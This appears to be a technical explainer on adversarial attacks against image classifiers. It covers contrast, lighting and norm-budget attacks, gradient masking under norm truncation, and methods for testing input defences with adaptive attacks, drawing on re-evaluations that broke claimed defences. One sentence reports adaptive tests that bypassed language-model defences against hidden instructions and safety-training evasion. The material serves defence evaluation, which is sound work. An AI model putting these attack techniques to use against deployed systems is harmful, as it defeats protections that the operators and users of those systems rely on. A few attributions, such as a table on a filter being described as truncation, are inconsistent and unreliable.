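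The term "contrast attack" can also refer to blending an image towards mid-grey. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the formula (1 − ε) × image + ε × grey, where grey is halfway between the darkest and brightest values in the dataset. With ε = 0.5 and grey = 0.5, pixels of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.3 and 0.5. Truncation cannot undo this change in their ratio from 1:5 to 3:5. The same paper found that reducing the number of colour levels protected a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only up to a certain ε. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (Idika and Akturk, 2021) describes versions that search for the smallest reduction in contrast that causes an error.

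Subtracting each image's average before truncation would cancel both the added constant and the blend towards grey, apart from the effects of clipping, but it would not help against uneven lighting. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) considers images distorted by sunlight or partly darkened by reflections, and proposes retraining on attacked images as a defence. A shadow that halves the brightness of one half of an evenly lit image rotates the image vector by about 18 degrees, and truncation does not undo the rotation.

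Simple lighting changes are not always effective. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), an earlier natural-light attack lowered the accuracy of four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by at most 3 percentage points, leaving it between 93% and 97%. Ordinary classifiers can be much more sensitive to lighting changes absent from their training images. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), their test accuracy was almost 30 points lower than that of classifiers trained to handle changes in contrast, even though no attacker had chosen the changes.

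### Budgets relative to the input's length

A relative budget limits the perturbation to a fraction of the input's own norm. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the rule

‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖x‖.

Johnson and Rim attacked a convolutional network with 99.48% clean accuracy on MNIST. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 88.40% using perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 7.5% of each image's norm. They note that relative and absolute budgets are nearly the same for l∞ attacks on MNIST, because the brightest pixel of almost every digit is close to 1. The two budgets would differ if the images were dimmed.

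A relative budget removes most of truncation's claimed gain. Under an absolute budget of 0.5, the input (3, 4) is safe but its copy at 40% brightness is not, although truncation turns both into (0.6, 0.8). Under a relative budget, both have a robust radius of 15%.

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, express the same comparison as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20 log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖/‖δ‖). The smallest successful attack has a ratio of 17.6 decibels for (3, 4) and 20.8 for the dimmed input. A higher ratio means the perturbation is smaller relative to the input, so the dimmed input is somewhat easier to attack, but the two ratios differ far less than the perturbation norms, 0.757 and 0.1.

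Relative budgets also have a problem, because brightening every pixel equally increases an image's norm without adding any content. A perturbation of norm 1 is 2.8% of the norm of the image with pixels of 0.1 and 0.5, but only 1.6% after 0.3 is added to every pixel. Galloway and colleagues found that such an offset shifts their robustness curves, and they recommend subtracting each image's mean before measuring its norm. The perturbation is then 5% of the norm in both cases.

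*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size instead of reporting a single figure at a fixed budget, which makes the effect of units easier to see. Dimming every image and perturbation by the same factor only compresses the curve horizontally, whereas using a single absolute budget would make the same classifier look less robust.

A relative budget still does not permit strong dimming. Reducing (3, 4) to a fifth of its brightness is a relative change of 80%, far above the 15% needed for a direct attack. To include it, a threat model can let the attacker multiply the image by any factor s between a stated minimum and 1, and apply the relative budget only to the added pattern:

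x′ = s(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖x‖.

If the attacker cannot dim the input below s = 0.4, they need an ε of 15% to flip the label of (3, 4). If the minimum is 0.2, an ε of 10% is enough, because adding (0, −0.5) and then dimming gives (0.6, 0.7). If the minimum is 0.175, dimming alone flips the label. A robustness claim therefore has to state the minimum brightness at which the correct label is still clear.

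## How should a robustness claim for truncation be tested?

Norm truncation can make an attack fail even when the network is as easy to fool as before, because it changes the gradients that most attacks follow. A fair test needs an attack designed to work despite this change and a comparison with the same network trained without truncation. Re-evaluations of other defences show that weaker tests have often led to false claims of robustness.

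### How truncation misleads an attack

When truncation is placed in front of a network, an attack's gradient also passes through the Jacobian of the truncation map. For inputs longer than r, the Jacobian removes the gradient's radial part and multiplies the rest by r/‖x‖.

In the earlier example, the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01 has a robust radius of 0.5 at the mid-grey image of length 50. Without truncation, the gradient of the score has length 1, and an attack that moves by 0.02 times the gradient at each step reaches the boundary in 25 steps. With truncation at r = 1, the gradient has length 0.02, so each step is only 0.0004 long and the same attack needs 1,250 steps. A tester who stopped after 100 steps would conclude that truncation had blocked the attack, although the robust radius is still 0.5.

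The error can also make truncation look harmful. Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. This gradient almost vanishes when a network is very confident. In a two-class network, reducing the margin from 10 to 0.2 makes the loss about 10,000 times as sensitive to the margin. Even after the fiftyfold reduction from truncation, the attack's steps are about 200 times as long as before.

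Both errors come from the step length. Dead zones are a more serious problem because the gradient is zero for every value below the threshold. On an MNIST digit, a gradient-based attack would not change the black background, even if raising a few background pixels above the threshold would flip the label. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) calls such missing or incorrect gradients "shattered" and distinguishes them from stochastic gradients, which depend on random choices made at test time. Norm truncation's gradients are correct but short, so they are easier to repair.

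### Attacks that cope with altered gradients

The simplest remedy is to divide the gradient g by its length before each step:

new input = projection of (x + α·g/‖g‖) onto the budget.

The factor r/‖x‖ then cancels, and every step has length α. The fast gradient sign method and l∞ PGD also avoid the problem, because they use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. In the linear example, removing the radial part changes the gradient by 1% at each pixel, so no sign changes.

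Normalised steps are also part of a fast minimum-norm attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the network instead of the most harmful one within a fixed budget. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes this attack. It takes a step of fixed length along the gradient, then rescales the whole perturbation, making it slightly shorter if the current image already fools the network and slightly longer if not. On ImageNet, it found shorter perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack and processed 1,000 images in under ten minutes, compared with over 35 hours.

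AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. It includes versions of PGD that adjust their step length, a minimum-norm attack and a gradient-free attack. One of its loss functions divides one gap between class scores by another, so multiplying all scores by the same factor does not change the loss. This makes AutoAttack a good starting point for testing norm truncation, but it does not adapt to a particular defence.

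An attacker can handle dead zones by using gradients from a smooth substitute for the truncation step, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that for preprocessing steps meant to remove noise, treating the step as if it left its input unchanged often works. Averaging gradients over a defence's random draws is called EOT (expectation over transformation).

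Gradient-free attacks change the image and observe only the network's output. They are a useful check, but they can also fail when the network is not robust. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that causes a systematic error in gradients estimated from the network's scores, which averaging many queries does not remove. Randomness can also disrupt an attack that uses only the predicted label. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* ran the boundary attack on a network with random noise in its layers, and only about 20% of the starting images that first fooled the network still did so when the main part of the attack began.

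### A test in six steps

1. State the budget on the original input, including the norm, and measure every perturbation there rather than after truncation.

2. Attack truncation and network together. Tramèr and colleagues recommend including preprocessing in the attack whenever possible. The tester should use normalised steps, AutoAttack, a minimum-norm attack and a gradient-free attack, and keep the most damaging result for each image. A network without biases provides an additional check on the attack itself, because a perturbation computed on the bare network must work equally well with truncation. If an attack on the combined system finds fewer adversarial inputs, the attack is at fault.

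3. Let the norm vary as a separate condition. The tester states a minimum brightness, then repeats the attack at several brightness levels from there up to full brightness. Gradients alone will not find this attack. Outside the ball they have no radial part, so they never indicate that dimming the image would help.

4. Compare with the same network retrained without truncation. Both networks need the same data and weight penalty, and enough training for the truncated one to compensate for its smaller inputs. If the training includes adversarial images, the attack that creates them must also work through truncation. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

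5. Increase the budget until accuracy approaches zero. With an l∞ budget of 1, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an attack that still left 16% accuracy at this budget, which revealed gradient masking. A truncated network may have another reason for stopping above zero. If it gives every input the same default label, it will keep 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes at any budget. Checking which labels it predicts separates the two cases.

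6. Report clean accuracy and the robust radius, and not just the change in the output. Since an attack gives only an upper bound on this radius, a certificate, where one is available, should supply a lower bound.

Two comparisons help detect a faulty attack. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, multi-step attacks should outperform single-step ones, and gradient-based attacks should outperform gradient-free ones. If either comparison gives the opposite result, the gradients may be misleading.

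### Input defences against an informed attacker

The strongest argument for attacking the whole system comes from *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, which compares defences that alter the input, including compression methods, fewer colour levels and several kinds of random noise. It uses a ResNet-18 with 93.56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 76.13% on ImageNet.

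Every method worked well against attackers unaware of the defence. The attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to 0%, and the defences restored it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. How well a defence worked depended on the size of the change it made to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, and hardly at all on the kind of change. This is because these attacks stop just beyond the class boundary, so almost any moderate disturbance can push the image back.

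A further experiment on CIFAR-10 used the Carlini–Wagner attack and varied the attacker's assumptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Frequency compression removes fine detail, and SVD compression rebuilds the image from its strongest patterns.

| Defence in use | Attacker assumes no defence | Attacker assumes the right defence | Attacker assumes Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency compression | 93.32 | 0.20 | 3.05 |
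| Fewer colour levels | 93.01 | 0.70 | 23.35 |
| SVD compression | 93.12 | 0.77 | 24.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.53 | 51.50 | 23.80 |
| Uniform noise | 91.60 | 48.05 | 39.15 |
| Laplace noise | 91.35 | 46.70 | 46.70 |

When the attacker knew which defence was in use, accuracy fell below 1% for all three methods without randomness. The random methods kept about half their accuracy, but only because the attacker took a single adaptive step. With more steps, the attacker could also reduce accuracy with noise to zero.

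For some guesses about which defence was in use, the attacker could succeed even when the guess was wrong. Perturbations designed for Laplace noise were more effective against Gaussian noise than those designed for Gaussian noise. But perturbations designed for frequency compression left accuracy at 79 to 83% under the other defences.

These attacks had no fixed limit on perturbation size, so an accuracy near zero does not by itself give the robust radius. In a separate test on a VGG-16 network, with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.4, frequency compression kept up to 50% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the compression, but accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker used gradients through it.

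Noise gave more lasting protection when the network was trained with it, especially with noise in every convolutional layer. Even then, averaging gradients over ten random draws lowered accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, so part of the apparent robustness came from random gradients.

The study did not test norm truncation, and its explanation for the early success of the other defences does not apply to it. Compression and noise change an image's direction, which can move it back across the boundary. Truncation keeps the direction, so in a network without biases it fails even against an attacker who does not know about it. The size of the change does not predict whether the label will change either, because truncating the mid-grey image to length 1 moves it by 49 without changing its label.

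### What re-evaluations have found

*Analysis of Random Perturbations* is one of many cases in which a stronger test reversed a promising result. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences in 2018, and seven relied on unusable gradients, according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026). Testing then improved. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

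Testing with adaptive attacks can still miss serious weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

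Similar failures appear in recent work. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers. It had performed well under AutoAttack. The table shows how its accuracy (in per cent) fell as they improved their own attack. Each row below the AutoAttack row adds to the attack in the row before it, and all attacks had an l∞ limit of 8/255.

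| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average of the layers' predictions | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The sample was only 100 images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The change that most improved the attack on CIFAR-10 was replacing the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions, which had hidden the useful gradients.

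Zhang and colleagues also showed that a simple check would have revealed that the attack in the original evaluation was too weak. The tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every test image is guaranteed to have a misclassified neighbour within the perturbation budget. An adequate attack should find all of these neighbours, but the original attack found only 60%. The same check would work for a truncated network.

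*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a defence for ImageNet classifiers. It compared PGD using the defence's own gradients with PGD using gradients from a U-Net trained to imitate the compression. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent after ten PGD steps with an l∞ limit of 4/255. CRDR is a compression model with a setting for how realistic the rebuilt image looks.

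| Compression | Clean | Own gradients | Substitute gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 5.19 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior appeared to withstand the attack completely until the attacker used substitute gradients. As a control, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's real gradients with random numbers, and the attack worked about as well as it had with the real ones. The real gradients had therefore given the attacker almost no information.

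High-realism CRDR was more resistant, and attacks using its own gradients worked better than those using substitutes, which suggests that gradient masking was not the main reason. But ten attack steps were too few, since 400 steps reduced its accuracy from 36.10% to 19.22% on a sample of 5,000 images. Accuracy fell to 1.30% when the perturbation limit was raised to 16/255, as it should under a stronger attack. Adding CRDR to eleven leading adversarially trained networks made all of them less accurate, so a gain on an ordinary network may not carry over to a robust one.

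Even an adaptive test can miss a weakness if it applies changes to the attack only separately. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from model inversion, in which attackers try to reconstruct training images. An earlier evaluation had tested a higher learning rate and a different loss separately, and it missed a weakness that using both together revealed. For truncation, the corresponding combination is a change in both brightness and direction.

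The problem extends beyond image classifiers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites adaptive tests from 2025 that bypassed eight language-model defences against hidden instructions and twelve against attempts to evade safety training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, concludes that no single procedure yet detects gradient masking in every kind of system.

### When the attacker breaks the rules

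The attack used to test a defence can also contain errors. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation reported near-zero accuracy for the multi-resolution defence, but its perturbations were far larger than the stated budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this to how the attack measured its changes. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image.

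The total change therefore kept growing, from about 15.8/255 after two rounds to 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. One image that Fort reproduced had changed by 83/255, and the noise was plainly visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their evaluation.

Fort, one of the defence's creators, measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks, using a stronger version of the network than Zhang and colleagues had attacked. In their corrected evaluation, Zhang and colleagues combined two attacks, which reduced accuracy to 13.6% on CIFAR-100 and 10.9% on CIFAR-10. The claim of near-zero accuracy was wrong, but the defence still lost most of the robustness it had shown under AutoAttack.

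Fort also reported that some perturbations within the limit changed what people saw. At a lecture, most of the audience labelled an altered picture of a house as a road, as the network had. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two pictures and a short list of possible answers, but it is a reason to check whether the original label still applies.

Truncation makes the budget error easy to repeat. If an attack shortens the mid-grey image to length 1 and measures its perturbation from there, the attacker gets 50 times the intended budget, even in a single round. Zhang and colleagues now save the final attacked images and evaluate them with a separate program. For truncation, that program should load the original images and measure every change against them before applying the defence.

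### How one input filter was tested in 2026

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested an input defence with many of these precautions. Their preprocessor adds random noise to the image, then repeatedly smooths it with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging nearby pixels of similar brightness. They used it during both training and testing.

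In a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, accuracy under an l∞ attack with a limit of about 8/255 was 0.2% without a defence, 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with noise alone and 36.5% with both. When the attacker averaged gradients over the randomness, accuracy with both fell to 18.9%. The filter, which like truncation is a fixed map with no randomness, gave almost no protection alone.

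They then trained larger networks adversarially, with and without the preprocessor, which provides the retrained control that a test of truncation would need. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent and the numbers of filter passes used in training and testing. WRN stands for WideResNet.

| Network, training epochs, filter passes | Clean, without / with | AutoAttack, without / with | AutoAttack with averaged gradients, with preprocessor |
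|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400, 10/50 | 87.44 / 86.32 | 58.28 / 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WRN-28-10, 400, 10/50 | 88.96 / 87.70 | 61.60 / 68.56 | 63.68 |
| WRN-28-10, 400, 20/80 | 88.96 / 88.24 | 61.60 / 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400, 20/80 | 90.12 / 90.52 | 64.40 / 73.08 | 70.9 |

Under standard AutoAttack, truncation appears to gain 7 to 9 percentage points. Averaging the gradients reduces this gain to between 2 and 6.5 points. Stalder and colleagues could not report how much the results vary between runs because training the larger networks required too much compute, so the smallest gain is uncertain.

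Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack for their own preprocessor. The attack creates perturbations on filtered images without the noise. Under other attacks, the preprocessor's advantage had grown as the budget increased beyond the one used in training. This extra advantage largely disappeared under the tailored attack, and they attribute the extra advantage to gradient masking by the filter. Some gain remained at the standard budget, which they take as evidence of real robustness.
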